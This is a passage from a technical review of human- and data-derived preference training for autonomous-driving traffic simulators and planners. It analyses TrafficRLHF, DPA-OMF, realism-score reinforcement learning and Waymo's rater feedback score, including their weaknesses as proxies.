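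The reward model also improved traffic models whose simulated futures were not in its training data. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned only the network that sets goals in BITS, and BITS's failure rate fell from 0.314 to 0.23 and its realism deviation from 1.220 to 0.83. For TrafficGen, they fine-tuned how the model generates trajectories but not how it places vehicles. Its failure rate fell from 0.39 to 0.22 and its realism deviation from 1.683 to 1.173.

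When Cao and colleagues collected new judgements of TrafficGen's own futures, its failure rate fell further, to 0.18. Keeping the judgements of CTG's futures but building the reward model on TrafficGen's encoder helped more, reducing the rate to 0.12. For BITS, judgements of its own futures gave 0.21, while the reward model with TrafficGen's encoder gave 0.25, slightly worse than the original reward model. Cao and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that a reward model may work best when it represents traffic in the same way as the model it trains. In CTG, fine-tuning only the encoder reduced the failure rate to 0.176, fine-tuning only the part that removes the noise reduced it to 0.102, and fine-tuning both gave the 0.054 in the table.

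### How much the raters contributed

The baselines may make the method look better than it is. Cao and colleagues' "before" figures for CTG match Zhong and colleagues' published figures to the third decimal in all ten cells, and so do the two figures for BITS. Zhong and colleagues measured theirs over 20 seconds of driving, but Cao and colleagues say all their rollouts lasted 10 seconds. If they copied the baselines, the original models had twice as long to fail as the models they were compared with.

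The size of the effect depends on when failures happen. If failures occur at a steady rate, CTG's failure rate of 0.271 over 20 seconds corresponds to about 0.146 over 10, and the reduction to 0.054 is 63% instead of 80%. For BITS, 0.314 corresponds to about 0.17, which is lower than the 0.23 after fine-tuning, so the improvement would disappear. TrafficGen's result is more reliable because Cao and colleagues retrained the model and so had to measure its baseline themselves.

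Some of CTG's gain in realism also only made up for realism lost to guidance. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, CTG had a realism deviation of 0.396 without guidance and 0.569 with guidance to avoid collisions. Fine-tuning brought the deviation down to 0.376, close to the value without guidance.

Cao and colleagues had only 500 judgements for the reward model. They trained it on up to 400 and checked it on the other 100. Its accuracy levelled off quickly, and with more data the results varied more from run to run, which they took as a possible sign of overfitting, so they used the version trained on 200. If more judgements make a reward model less reliable, the problem may be too little variety in the scenes. Cao and colleagues point to the small size of nuScenes, which has 850 annotated scenes.

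Cao and colleagues also report a "reward cost" as a measure of human preference, which fell from 13.21 to 3.7 for CTG. PPO was optimising this same learned reward, so the improvement shows little more than that the optimisation worked. Tien and colleagues' spinning robot arm also scored well on its learned reward. Cao and colleagues do not report asking raters to compare traffic from before and after fine-tuning, which would have been a direct test.

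The types of failure that fell most are ones a program can detect without raters. BITS already penalises collisions and road departures when it chooses a move, and CTG's guidance can target either. Guidance alone gave mixed results, and the rule against leaving the road raised CTG's failure rate from 0.301 to 0.455. However, guidance only corrects individual trajectories, while PPO changes the model that generates them. Cao and colleagues did not run PPO with a plain penalty for collisions and road departures, so their results don't show what the raters added. Human judgement should matter most for behaviour that is hard to define, such as hesitation at a junction, which neither of their main measures captures.

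### Traffic that is too well behaved

A reward model can't learn how often something should happen from comparisons of single clips. Real drivers do crash, but so rarely that a careful rater will usually find the version of a scene without a crash more realistic. When raters reject every option, TrafficRLHF counts the recorded future as the winner, which also favours scenes without crashes because recorded futures almost never contain one. The reward model therefore learns to give crashes a low score. That ranks the clips correctly, but reinforcement learning then makes crashes as rare as it can instead of matching their real frequency.

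The optimal policy under a KL penalty, described in the first section, crashes at a rate that depends on β. Suppose a traffic model crashes in 20% of its rollouts, and the reward model scores a crash 0.8 lower than a safe drive. With β at 0.5, the optimal policy crashes in about 5% of rollouts. With β at 0.1, it crashes in about one in 12,000. Neither result depends on how often real drivers crash. In TrafficRLHF, α has a similar role to β, and Cao and colleagues did not tune it to match crash statistics.

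Close passes, late yielding and rude merging can disappear in the same way if raters think they look wrong. A planner tested in such traffic faces fewer situations where it could fail, so it looks safer than it is.

The traffic that TrafficRLHF produced still has the opposite problem of too many crashes. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reports a real crash rate of 1.21 per 10,000 km at a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, one of the most crash-prone in the state. At that rate, about one in 40,000 ten-second trips at 36 km/h would end in a crash. In fine-tuned CTG, about one vehicle in 19 fails within ten seconds, although this includes leaving the road. Most of these failures must be model errors, and removing them makes the traffic more realistic. But a simulator can produce far too many impossible crashes and too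 few ordinary near-misses at the same time. Removing the crashes may also remove near-misses, and a lower failure rate would not reveal that loss.

Yan and colleagues built a simulator of the Ann Arbor roundabout that deliberately allows some dangerous driving. When their traffic model is about to produce a conflict, a second network usually corrects the vehicle's movement, but the simulator sometimes skips the correction. They set the probability of skipping it to fit the real crash statistics. Over about 15,000 simulated hours, the traffic had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 in real traffic.

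The crash rate matches closely partly because of that calibration. The simulator also reproduced how close vehicles came in near-misses and how soon one vehicle entered a spot after another had left it, which is better evidence of realism. The method needs detailed trajectories and crash reports from the place it simulates, and Yan and colleagues validated crashes at only one roundabout. They also note that vehicles in many imitation-based simulators crash much more often than in real traffic, and that most developers of these simulators never compared simulated crashes with real data.

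Cao and colleagues did not test planners in their fine-tuned traffic, so the evidence on planners comes from other traffic, which is passive for a different reason. In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) tested 14 planners in nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator that scores driving out of 100. By default, the other cars in nuPlan follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule that adjusts speed to the car ahead and ignores neighbouring lanes. Hagedorn and colleagues instead controlled these cars with SMART, a learned traffic model that had done well on Waymo's realism benchmark, which the next section covers.

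Nearly all planners scored lower on the standard test set. Planners trained by imitation lost 5.17 points on average, planners that combine learning with rules lost 3.25, and rule-based planners lost 2.0. Hagedorn and colleagues attribute the inflated scores to IDM cars leaving large gaps and yielding early. However, some planners did better in lane changes, where SMART cars react to a merging vehicle that IDM cars would ignore.

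A planner trained in passive traffic may also do poorly in other kinds of traffic. CaRL, which was trained by reinforcement learning among IDM cars, was the best planner overall. But in ten lane-change scenes with dense traffic, its score dropped from 66 to 29 when SMART controlled the other cars. In medium traffic its score rose from 38 to 49, so the drop in those ten scenes is weak evidence.

Part of the overall drop is unrelated to planning, since the recorded human drive also lost four points when Hagedorn and colleagues replayed it among SMART cars. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) offers a partial explanation for such shifts: some of nuPlan's rules reward closeness to the recording, and the recording becomes harder to follow as traffic reacts more.

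Some scores rose with another learned traffic model, the diffusion model used in *nuPlan-R* (2025). On a set of hard scenes, the recorded human drive's score rose from 68.80 to 85.85 and the learned planner GC-PGP's rose from 42.80 to 46.13, whereas Hagedorn and colleagues had found drops of about five and two points on the same set. The IDM rule used as a planner lost points in both studies. The behaviour of the other cars clearly affects a planner's score, but these studies do not show how much preference training would inflate it.

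### Generating dangerous scenes separately

A developer could accept well-behaved everyday traffic and produce the dangerous scenes by other means. In highway simulations, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* reports that making dangerous manoeuvres more frequent sped up the measurement of accident rates by several orders of magnitude, with the same accuracy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, use the same principle, called importance sampling, in a proposed safety test for self-driving cars. The tester produces danger too often on purpose and then gives each result a weight:

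weight = probability in normal traffic / probability in the test

Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 in normal traffic is a dangerous cut-in, and the tester raises this to one in 10. Each cut-in in the test has a weight of 1/1,000. If the planner crashes in a fifth of the cut-ins and never otherwise, it crashes in 2% of test encounters. Multiplying this by the weight gives the rate for normal traffic, one crash in 50,000 encounters. A thousand test encounters produce about 20 crashes to analyse, while a thousand encounters in normal traffic would most likely produce none.

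The calculation is only as accurate as the probability of a cut-in in normal traffic, which comes from the traffic model. If preference training has made dangerous cut-ins a hundred times rarer in that model, the same test gives one crash in five million encounters, and the planner looks a hundred times safer. If the model never produces cut-ins, their weight is zero and the crashes do not count. Generating dangerous scenes separately can therefore still show how a planner fails, but estimating how often it will fail requires a model of everyday traffic in which dangerous events are as frequent as they are in reality.

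Liu and colleagues recognise that realistic everyday driving does not guarantee a realistic crash rate, so they add human error. At each time step, every simulated vehicle has some chance of overlooking one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. They adjust the error probabilities until the mix of crash types matches real statistics. In the research they draw on, about 41% of crashes come from failing to notice something and about 33% from bad decisions. A developer could add such errors after preference training to bring back crashes caused by inattention, but overlooking a neighbour is a poor model of a driver who sees the other car and pushes in anyway.

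A single traffic model can also have an adjustable level of risk. In *RADE* (2025), raising the setting from low to high roughly doubled the density of near-misses in which one vehicle reached a spot less than 0.4 seconds after another had left it. A developer who wants realistic traffic still has to find the setting that matches real roads.

Separately generated crashes can also be unrealistic. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, compared crashes from two earlier generators with reconstructed real crashes. Real drivers mostly brake in the last seconds, but the generated cars mostly kept accelerating towards the tested car. Their own generator, CrashSim, looks up a similar real crash and uses its timing and movements to guide a diffusion model. Emergency reactions take up 32% of the course of a real crash, 22%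 of a CrashSim crash and 12% when CrashSim runs without the real examples.

Peng and colleagues then tested five planners on ordinary nuScenes traffic and on more than 4,000 generated crashes and near-crashes. On a normalised scale, the gap between the best and the worst planner was 0.08 in ordinary traffic and 0.58 in the dangerous scenes. Ordinary traffic is therefore a poor test of which planner is safer, even before preference training makes the traffic more polite.

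Raters could help with these scenes by comparing two crashes that begin from the same starting scene and picking the one that unfolds more like a real crash, including whether anyone brakes. Training on their labels would then improve how the simulated drivers behave without making crashes rarer, and the crash rate could come from accident statistics. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues collected such comparisons.

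## Inferring preferences from recorded traffic

TrafficRLHF needed a person to watch every scene in its training data. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models* (Tian and Goel, 2025) uses recorded traffic instead of a human rater. Its traffic model generates many rollouts from a recorded scene, and an algorithm ranks them by how closely they resemble what the real road users did next. The model then trains on pairs from this ranking. The method is called DPA-OMF, short for direct preference alignment from occupancy measure matching feedback.

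Tian and Goel turned to recordings because people are slow at judging busy scenes. Scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset contain up to 128 road users, and a rater who compares two rollouts may have to follow all of them twice. Tian and Goel timed five people who ranked 500 pairs by realism. On average, a pair took 0.7 seconds with one road user, 9.8 seconds with 20 and 42.1 seconds with 80. They estimate that one person would need about 633 days to label the pairs they used for training. That looks optimistic, because the dataset has nearly 487,000 training scenes, and labeling 16 pairs for each in 633 days would allow only seven seconds per pair, even if the person worked day and night.

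### Occupancy measures and optimal transport

The simplest measure of closeness is displacement error, the average distance between simulated and recorded positions at each moment. It penalises a car that does the right thing slightly late. Tian and Goel instead compare occupancy measures, which describe the share of time a road user spends in each state but not the order in which it visits them.

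Comparing speeds at each time step can favour a rollout that misses a manoeuvre over one that performs it late. For example, over three time steps, a recorded car drives at 6 m/s, slows to 2 m/s for a pedestrian and returns to 6 m/s. In rollout A, the car slows one step late, with speeds of 6, 6 and 2 m/s. In rollout B, it drives at 5 m/s throughout. A differs from the recording by 0, 4 and 4 m/s, an average of 2.67 m/s, and B by 1, 3 and 1 m/s, an average of 1.67 m/s. The comparison favours B, although the car slows down only in A.

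Optimal transport measures the distance between two occupancy measures as the cheapest way to turn one into the other. Each time step is a pile holding a third of the total weight. Moving weight from a simulated step to a recorded step costs the amount moved times the difference between the two states:

distance = sum over all pairs of steps of (weight moved × difference)

The plan must use up every simulated pile and fill every recorded one. For rollout A, the differences are:

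| Rollout A | Recorded step 1 (6 m/s) | Recorded step 2 (2 m/s) | Recorded step 3 (6 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (6 m/s) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Step 2 (6 m/s) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Step 3 (2 m/s) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The plan with the smallest distance matches A's second step with the recorded third and A's third with the recorded second, which gives a distance of 0. For rollout B, every plan gives a distance of (1 + 3 + 1) / 3 = 1.67, so A now ranks higher. Tian and Goel solve this problem separately for each road user and add up the distances to get one number for the whole rollout.

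### From distances to preference pairs

Speed alone would be a dangerous basis for a ranking, because a car that brakes one step late may hit the pedestrian. Tian and Goel describe each state by five features and weight them by hand:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Collision | 10 |
| Distance to the road edge | 5 |
| Smallest clearance to other road users | 2 |
| Control effort, a measure of comfort | 1 |
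| Speed | 1 |

Suppose the car in rollout A does hit the pedestrian in the second step, and the collision feature is 1 during a collision and 0 otherwise. If the weight multiplies the difference, the distance between that step and its matched recorded step is 10, A's distance rises to 3.33, and B ranks higher. With a weight of 1 on collisions, A's distance would be only 0.33, and the model would learn to prefer the rollout with the collision.

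For each scene, Tian and Goel sampled 64 rollouts from the model as imitation had left it. They paired the 16 closest to the recording with the 16 farthest and discarded the 32 in between. Training then uses a close relative of DPO. If P_t is the new model's probability for the road users' joint movement at step t, and Q_t the reference model's, each rollout has the score

S = α × sum over t of γ^t × ln(P_t / Q_t)

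and training minimises

loss = −ln σ(S_close − S_far)

With γ at 1, this is the DPO loss with α in place of β. A smaller γ makes later steps count less. Equation 4 in the paper has the wrong sign, so it maximises this loss, which would make the far rollouts more likely. The paper's plots show the close rollouts becoming more likely during training and the far ones less likely, so Tian and Goel must have minimised the loss.

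### Waymo's realism score

Tian and Goel tested their model with the realism score of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition for traffic models. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) define realistic traffic in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* as traffic that matches the full distribution of human behaviour. Each scene has only one recorded future, so they test how probable that future is under the simulator.

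The traffic model receives a map and about one second of history, and produces 32 rollouts of eight seconds. For each feature, such as speed, the scoring program sorts the simulated values into a histogram. It finds the share in the same bin as the recorded value at each time step, then takes the geometric mean of these shares over time. Suppose a recorded car spends half its time in each of two speed bins, and the rollouts put 40% of their speeds in one and 10% in the other. The speed score is √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2. Rollouts that copied the recording exactly would put 50% in each bin and score only 0.5.

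The overall score is a weighted average over features of motion, interaction and map compliance. In *RLFTSim*, Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) measured 0.829 for copies of the recording, which is a practical ceiling for the current version. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists 0.3985 for traffic that keeps its speed and heading. Scores from different years are not comparable. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, the 2025 version added red-light violations and changed how the program measures time to collision.

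Montali and colleagues gave collisions and road departures double weight to promote safety. In the 2025 version, each makes up a quarter of the score (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025, *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*). Nobody crashes in nearly every recording, so a model does best on the collision component by almost never crashing. Thirty-two rollouts per scene are also far too few to distinguish a realistic crash rate from no crashes at all. Montali and colleagues warn that minimising collisions can remove some of the rare behaviour found in real driving, such as distracted driving. The score can therefore favour the overly polite traffic described in the previous section.

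Entrants also simulate the self-driving car themselves, so a high score is weak evidence that the traffic would respond realistically to somebody else's planner.

### Results with inferred preferences

Tian and Goel used a small traffic model with one million parameters, based on Waymo's earlier MotionLM design. They compared DPA-OMF with four other ways of using the same recordings. The last column gives the displacement error of the rollout closest to the recording, so lower is better.

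| Training after imitation | Realism | Displacement error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.721 | 1.398 |
| Pairs ranked by displacement error | 0.714 | 1.379 |
| Imitating the rollouts with the lowest displacement error | 0.715 | 1.392 |
| Imitating the rollouts closest by optimal transport | 0.723 | 1.428 |
| Preferring the recording to every rollout | 0.720 | 1.539 |
| DPA-OMF | 0.739 | 1.413 |

Most of DPA-OMF's gain came from keeping road users where they belong on the map. Its map compliance score rose from 0.815 to 0.867, while its interaction score rose only from 0.778 to 0.786 and its motion score fell from 0.417 to 0.415. Other models still scored higher overall, including SMART (102 million parameters) at 0.761 and BehaviorGPT (three million) at 0.747. Tian and Goel attribute this gap to the limits of their small starting model.

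Ranking rollouts by displacement error made the model less realistic, although its best rollout came closer to the recorded path. In an earlier check that suggested why, Tian and Goel sampled 128 rollouts per scene, sorted them by displacement error and by optimal transport distance, and measured the realism of successive groups of 32. Realism stopped improving beyond a certain point as displacement error fell, but kept improving for longer as optimal transport distance fell.

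Imitating the best rollouts also helped little, because it made the bad ones more likely too. Both kinds come from the same model and share many movements, so the model needs examples of what to avoid.

The comparison with "preferring the recording to every rollout" tests a shortcut that language model developers have used, treating every model sample as bad. A model trained this way gave the closer of two rollouts the higher probability only 52% of the time, hardly better than chance, compared with 84% after DPA-OMF. Because the model had already trained on the recording, it gave the recording a far higher probability than any rollout, and further training mostly widened that gap.

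Tian and Goel also trained a separate network to distinguish recordings from rollouts, with 83% accuracy. But it relied heavily on smoothness, because real vehicles move smoothly and the simulated ones often zigzagged. It gave a human-like but jittery rollout a 19% chance of being preferred, and gave a smooth rollout in which vehicles got stuck on the road an 88% chance. This is the reward misidentification that Tien and colleagues found in robot tasks. TrafficRLHF's reward model could learn the same shortcut from the pairs in which the recording counts as preferred.

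The choice of features mattered as much as the choice of pairs:

| Features in the distance | Realism | Displacement error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.739 | 1.413 |
| Collision only | 0.724 | 1.527 |
| Progress only | 0.710 | 1.483 |
| Comfort only | 0.705 | 1.581 |

Training with a distance based only on comfort made the model clearly worse than no preference training. A distance that ignores collisions can rank a smooth crash above a safe but abrupt stop, and Tian and Goel report that collisions increased when the distance used only comfort or only progress. Using only collision status helped slightly, perhaps because the original model drove reasonably well but responded too little to other vehicles.

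### A measured case of over-optimisation

Tian and Goel varied the number of preference pairs and tracked realism as the model drifted from the reference model, as measured by KL divergence. With an average of half a pair per training scene, the model drifted and became less realistic than it had been before. With more pairs, the same amount of drift produced more realism, but realism still eventually fell as the drift continued.

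They attribute both declines to over-optimisation. With very few pairs, ordinary overfitting is at least as good an explanation, since the model can learn the individual pairs without learning what the closer rollouts have in common. The later decline with plentiful data is better evidence of over-optimisation, because training on the same labels had first made the traffic more realistic. Developers would miss the turning point if they watched only the training loss, so they would need to measure realism separately during training.

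Half a pair per scene would be more than 240,000 pairs across the whole dataset, about a hundred times as many as TrafficRLHF had. Cao and colleagues still reported improvements with TrafficRLHF, but they trained a reward model first and kept the original imitation objective throughout. The number of labels a method needs evidently depends on the rest of the training. DPA-OMF needs so many that only automatic labels are practical.

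The curve uses Waymo's score to measure realism, but that score is also a proxy, so the traffic might stop looking more realistic to people before or after the score peaks.

### Whose preferences these are

Tian and Goel describe their labels as human preferences implicit in the recordings. A recording shows what a person chose to do, but not what else they would have accepted. A driver who waited for a gap might have been just as happy to pull out earlier. Occupancy measures allow for some of these alternatives, because a rollout that follows a different path can still rank highly if its speeds and clearances are similar to those in the recording. But waiting and pulling out involve different speeds, so the ranking penalises whichever option the recorded driver did not choose.

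Engineers choose the features and weights. They weighted a collision ten times as heavily as a unit of speed, and in the pedestrian example that weight determined which rollout was preferred. Tian and Goel acknowledge that the rollout with the smaller distance is not always the preferred one. They defend hand-picked features, arguing that the industry has tested them and that developers often want to improve something specific, such as progress. Learned features might capture more but could also introduce accidental correlations like the one with smoothness.

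Tian and Goel report how long the five participants took to rank 500 pairs by realism, but not how often their rankings agreed with the distance, which would have been a direct check. Their main evidence is the realism score, which uses the same kinds of features as the distance. The calculations differ, since the distance compares one rollout with the recording and the score measures how probable the recording is given all 32 rollouts. But neither measures who had the right of way, for instance, so training could make vehicles respect it less without affecting either number.

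The labels reward resemblance to the recorded driving, even when that driving is bad. If the recorded driver tailgated, the rollout that tailgates at the same distance ranks higher. That is correct for a traffic model, but a planner trained on the same labels would learn to tailgate.

### Training directly on the realism score

A program computes the realism score, so developers can also use it as a reward, without preference pairs. Pei and colleagues did this with SMART-R1, which starts from a seven-million-parameter version of SMART. The model generates rollouts, and the advantage is their realism score minus 0.77, roughly the model's average score before this stage. A KL penalty keeps the model close to the reference model.

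Pei and colleagues placed this reinforcement learning between two rounds of CAT-K, a closed-loop imitation method. In CAT-K, the model drives through the scene and, at each step, picks from its most likely movements the one that stays closest to the recording. Training on these choices teaches it to recover from its own errors. On a small validation set, the model scored 0.7734 after the first round of CAT-K, 0.7740 after reinforcement learning, and 0.7746 after the second round. Two rounds of CAT-K without reinforcement learning between them gave 0.7730.

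In the same test, PPO lowered the score to 0.7611, DPO to 0.7682 and GRPO to 0.7701. The DPO result counts against Tian and Goel's expectation that preference pairs would also improve stronger traffic models, but only weakly, because DPO's outcome depends on how the developer chooses the pairs.

Ahmadi and colleagues object to DPA-OMF because it throws away many of its rollouts and trains on pairs from the original model instead of the current one. Their method, RLFTSim, uses every rollout from the current model. The difficulty is that the realism score applies to a whole set of rollouts, so it does not show which ones helped. They therefore compute it again with each rollout left out:

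reward of a rollout = average of all leave-one-out scores − score without this rollout

Suppose a set of four rollouts scores 0.76 without the first, 0.78 without the second, and 0.77 without the third or without the fourth. Each rollout's reward is the average of these scores, 0.77, minus the score without that rollout, so the rewards are 0.01, −0.01, 0 and 0. The first rollout gets a positive reward because the set is less realistic without it. This scheme also preserves variety, since a rare manoeuvre can be rewarded for covering something that the other rollouts miss.

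On the full validation set, this reward raised realism from 0.7804 to 0.7830, while scoring each rollout on its own raised it to 0.7821. Ahmadi and colleagues emphasise that their reward varies much less as the number of rollouts grows, but part of that reduction occurs simply because each rollout has less influence on a larger set.

Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026), in *AutoWorld*, collected scores under the 2025 version:

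| Traffic model | Main addition to ordinary imitation | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | None | 0.7814 |
| CAT-K | Imitation in closed loop | 0.7846 |
| TrajTok | A better vocabulary of movements | 0.7852 |
| RLFTSim | Reinforcement learning on the realism score | 0.7857 |
| SMART-R1 | Reinforcement learning on the realism score | 0.7858 |
| DecompGAIL | Reinforcement learning against a network that detects simulated traffic | 0.7864 |
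| AutoWorld | Forecasts learned from laser scans | 0.7865 |

Ahmadi and colleagues report 0.7867 for RLFTSim, but in their comparison they give every model the maximum score for obeying traffic lights, which appears to account for the difference. Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal competition for 2026, though the leaderboards remain open.

Training on the score has improved results very little beyond what imitation can achieve. AutoWorld uses no reward and scores about the same as the best of the others. Ahmadi and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.0003, so the ranking of the top four means little. DecompGAIL's result also shows that a network trained to separate real from simulated traffic can provide a useful reward, although Tian and Goel found that a simpler version failed.

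Fine-tuning helps more when the starting model is weak. Ahmadi and colleagues raised the score of a barely trained SMART model from 0.7507 to 0.7642. They raised a fully trained one only from 0.7769 to 0.7818, which closed less than a tenth of the gap to the ceiling. Both RLFTSim and CAT-K peaked within one pass through the training data. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that the plateau may partly reflect flaws in the score.

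These developers train and test on the same score, so over-optimisation cannot be detected from a higher place on the leaderboard. Detecting it requires a separate measurement. Collisions can be measured separately, although they are also part of the score. Ahmadi and colleagues compared three versions on a subset of the validation scenes. The off-road figures cover all scored road users, who can include pedestrians.

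| Reward | Realism | Collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7769 | 5.67% | 15.14% |
| Realism score | 0.7818 | 4.53% | 14.71% |
| Penalty for collisions and leaving the road | 0.7769 | 4.51% | 13.95% |

Training the model on realism reduced collisions almost as much as penalizing them explicitly, so there is no sign that it raised its score at the expense of safety. The model is near the top of the leaderboard, but its collision rate of 4.53% within eight seconds is still far above that of real traffic. The explicit penalty kept more road users from leaving the road but did not make the traffic more realistic overall.

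*Learning Rollout from Sampling* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines realism and safety in a hand-made reward for GRPO. At each step, the reward is a number between 0 and 1 that falls with distance from the recorded position, and a collision flips its sign. A vehicle that collides near its recorded position therefore receives almost −1, while one that collides far from it receives almost 0, so the reward favours crashes that look less like the recording. On an older version of the realism score, the method raised SMART from 0.7591 to 0.7675 but CAT-K only from 0.7687 to 0.7688.

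Realism and safety can also rank models differently. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared a version of SMART fine-tuned in closed loop with policies that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves and partly from a little human data. SMART scored higher on realism (0.755 against 0.725) but collided more often and completed fewer tasks.

Waymo's score also covers only the self-driving car and up to eight selected road users per scene, so misbehavior by the rest of the traffic barely lowers it. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) therefore adds a second test that counts collisions, road departures and traffic violations among all moving road users.

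## Waymo's expert-rated trajectories and the planners trained on them

Planners that copy recorded drivers also copy their mistakes, so Waymo returned to human judgement. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of rare and difficult driving scenes in which trained raters scored several possible trajectories. It also defines the rater feedback score (RFS), which measures how closely a planner's trajectory matches the ones raters scored highly. Developers now use RFS both to rank planners and as a training reward.

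### Rare scenes and three candidate trajectories

The dataset has 4,021 20-second segments, with video from eight cameras around the car. The scenes include animals and furniture on the road, cyclists losing control, cars cutting in, and roadworks where uniformed people direct traffic. In a check on 6.4 million miles of driving logs, Waymo's automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept roughly 30% of that, so scenes of this kind make up about 0.03% of the driving.

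Waymo assigned 2,037 segments to training, 479 to validation and 1,505 to testing. It published ratings only for the validation segments, and it scores test submissions against hidden ratings. A planner receives the camera images, the car's motion over the past four seconds and an instruction to go left, right or straight. It returns the car's positions for the next five seconds.

Raters first choose the critical moment of a segment. They watch the whole video, work out the correct driving decision and look for the earliest frame in which the hazard is visible. The instructions also require a frame in which the car has already started to react, for example by braking. The planner's input can therefore contain the beginning of the correct response, so a good score is weaker evidence that the planner would have noticed the hazard by itself.

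A motion-prediction model then generates up to 64 trajectories from the critical moment. Software groups them by driving decision, such as slowing down or changing lane, and gives the rater a varied selection, usually fewer than 12. The rater picks three. At least one must show appropriate driving, and the others should show different behaviour, which may be worse.

Raters can replay the scene and see how each trajectory fits with what the other road users did next. But those road users were responding to the recorded car. If a candidate trajectory stops sooner than the recorded car did, raters can't tell from the replay whether the driver behind would have braked in time.

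### Points off for each fault

Every trajectory starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault:

| Criterion | Example of a fault | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collision or near-miss | 2 |
| Legality | Breaking a traffic law | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late | 2 |
| Braking necessity | Sudden or overcautious braking | 1 |
| Efficiency | Hesitation or a needless lane change | 1 |

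Raters can choose to deduct more points when several faults occur together. The best trajectory in each scene scores at least 6 points, which Xu and colleagues regard as the minimum for safe and feasible driving.

Because the deductions add up, safety can be traded against efficiency. A trajectory loses 2 points for a near-miss, the same as for needless braking plus some hesitation. Read literally, the rubric still gives 8 points to a trajectory whose only fault is a collision. Raters presumably deduct more, but the rubric allows extra deductions only for combined faults. If the collision is also illegal and results from a late reaction, the trajectory keeps 4 points before any extra deduction. NAVSIM's score, by contrast, falls to zero after an at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. Xu and colleagues do not report how many raters scored each scene or how often they agreed,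 so it is hard to tell how consistently the raters treated such cases.

### From three ratings to a score for any trajectory

A planner's trajectory will rarely coincide with a rated one. RFS therefore draws a rectangle, called a trust region, around each rated trajectory's position at 3 seconds and again at 5 seconds. The tolerances depend on v, the rated trajectory's initial speed in metres per second. Between 1.4 and 11 m/s, the scaling factor is

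scale = 0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 1.4) / 9.6

The factor is 0.5 below that range and 1 above it. The sideways tolerance is 1.0 m at 3 seconds and 1.8 m at 5 seconds, each multiplied by the factor. The tolerance along the direction of travel is four times as large.

| Initial speed | Sideways, 3 s | Sideways, 5 s | Lengthwise, 3 s | Lengthwise, 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 m/s | 0.50 m | 0.90 m | 2.00 m | 3.60 m |
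| 6 m/s | 0.74 m | 1.33 m | 2.96 m | 5.33 m |
| 11 m/s or more | 1.00 m | 1.80 m | 4.00 m | 7.20 m |

Let s be the rating of a trajectory, and let e be the planner's error divided by the tolerance, in whichever direction this ratio is larger. The score from that rated trajectory is

score = s × 0.1^max(e − 1, 0)

The planner gets the full rating inside the trust region, and the score falls by a factor of ten for each tolerance width beyond it. At each of the two times, RFS takes the highest score from the three rated trajectories. It then averages the two scores, with a minimum of 4.

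Suppose a plan's best match is a 9-point trajectory that starts at 6 m/s. At 3 seconds the plan is 1.2 m to one side of it and the tolerance is 0.74 m, so e is 1.2 / 0.74 = 1.62 and the score is 9 × 0.1^0.62, or about 2.1. At 5 seconds the plan is within tolerance and scores 9. The average of the two scores is about 5.6.

The score drops steeply outside the trust region. A plan that misses a perfect 10-point trajectory by 1.4 times the tolerance at both moments already gets the minimum score of 4. In practice, RFS depends mostly on whether the plan matches a rated trajectory and, if so, which one.

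The scoring rule on the benchmark's official page, Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, matches a plan to the closest rated trajectory, whereas the paper's rule matches it to the one that gives the highest score. If a plan lies in the trust regions of both a 9-point and a 5-point trajectory but is closer to the 5-point one, it scores 5 by the page's rule and 9 by the paper's. The leaderboard averages RFS within each of 11 scene types and then across the types, so a scene of a rare type counts for more than one of a common type.

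### What a high score can hide

Very different plans can get the floor score of 4. A plan that exactly follows a trajectory rated 0 scores 4, and so does a harmless plan that resembles none of the three candidates. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, raters had scored staying in lane and changing lane, and a planner that drove fast between the two got the floor score. A 4 could therefore mean a crash or just an unusual route. The floor also weakens RFS as a reward, because if all of a planner's samples for a scene score 4, GRPO does not favor the harmless ones over the crashes.

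The lengthwise tolerance can let a plan that causes a collision score as well as the best trajectory. Waymo made the tolerance large because distances are hard to judge from camera images. Suppose the best trajectory starts at 6 m/s and stops 2 m short of a pedestrian. A plan that is within tolerance at 3 seconds but ends 5 m further along the road gets the same rating, even though it would hit the pedestrian. A low rating for another of the three candidates that did hit the pedestrian would not lower the plan's score, because RFS takes the maximum.

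Averaging over scenes can also make a planner look better when it crashes more. If training removed a 1-point inefficiency in 20 scenes out of 100 but introduced a crash in three others, lowering the score in each from 9 to 4, the planner would gain 20 points and lose 15. Its average would rise by 0.05, which is about the size of several of the differences between leading planners.

RFS is also an open-loop measure. Xu and colleagues chose this because simulating realistic camera images for a closed-loop test would take too much computing power.

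### Waymo's case for human ratings

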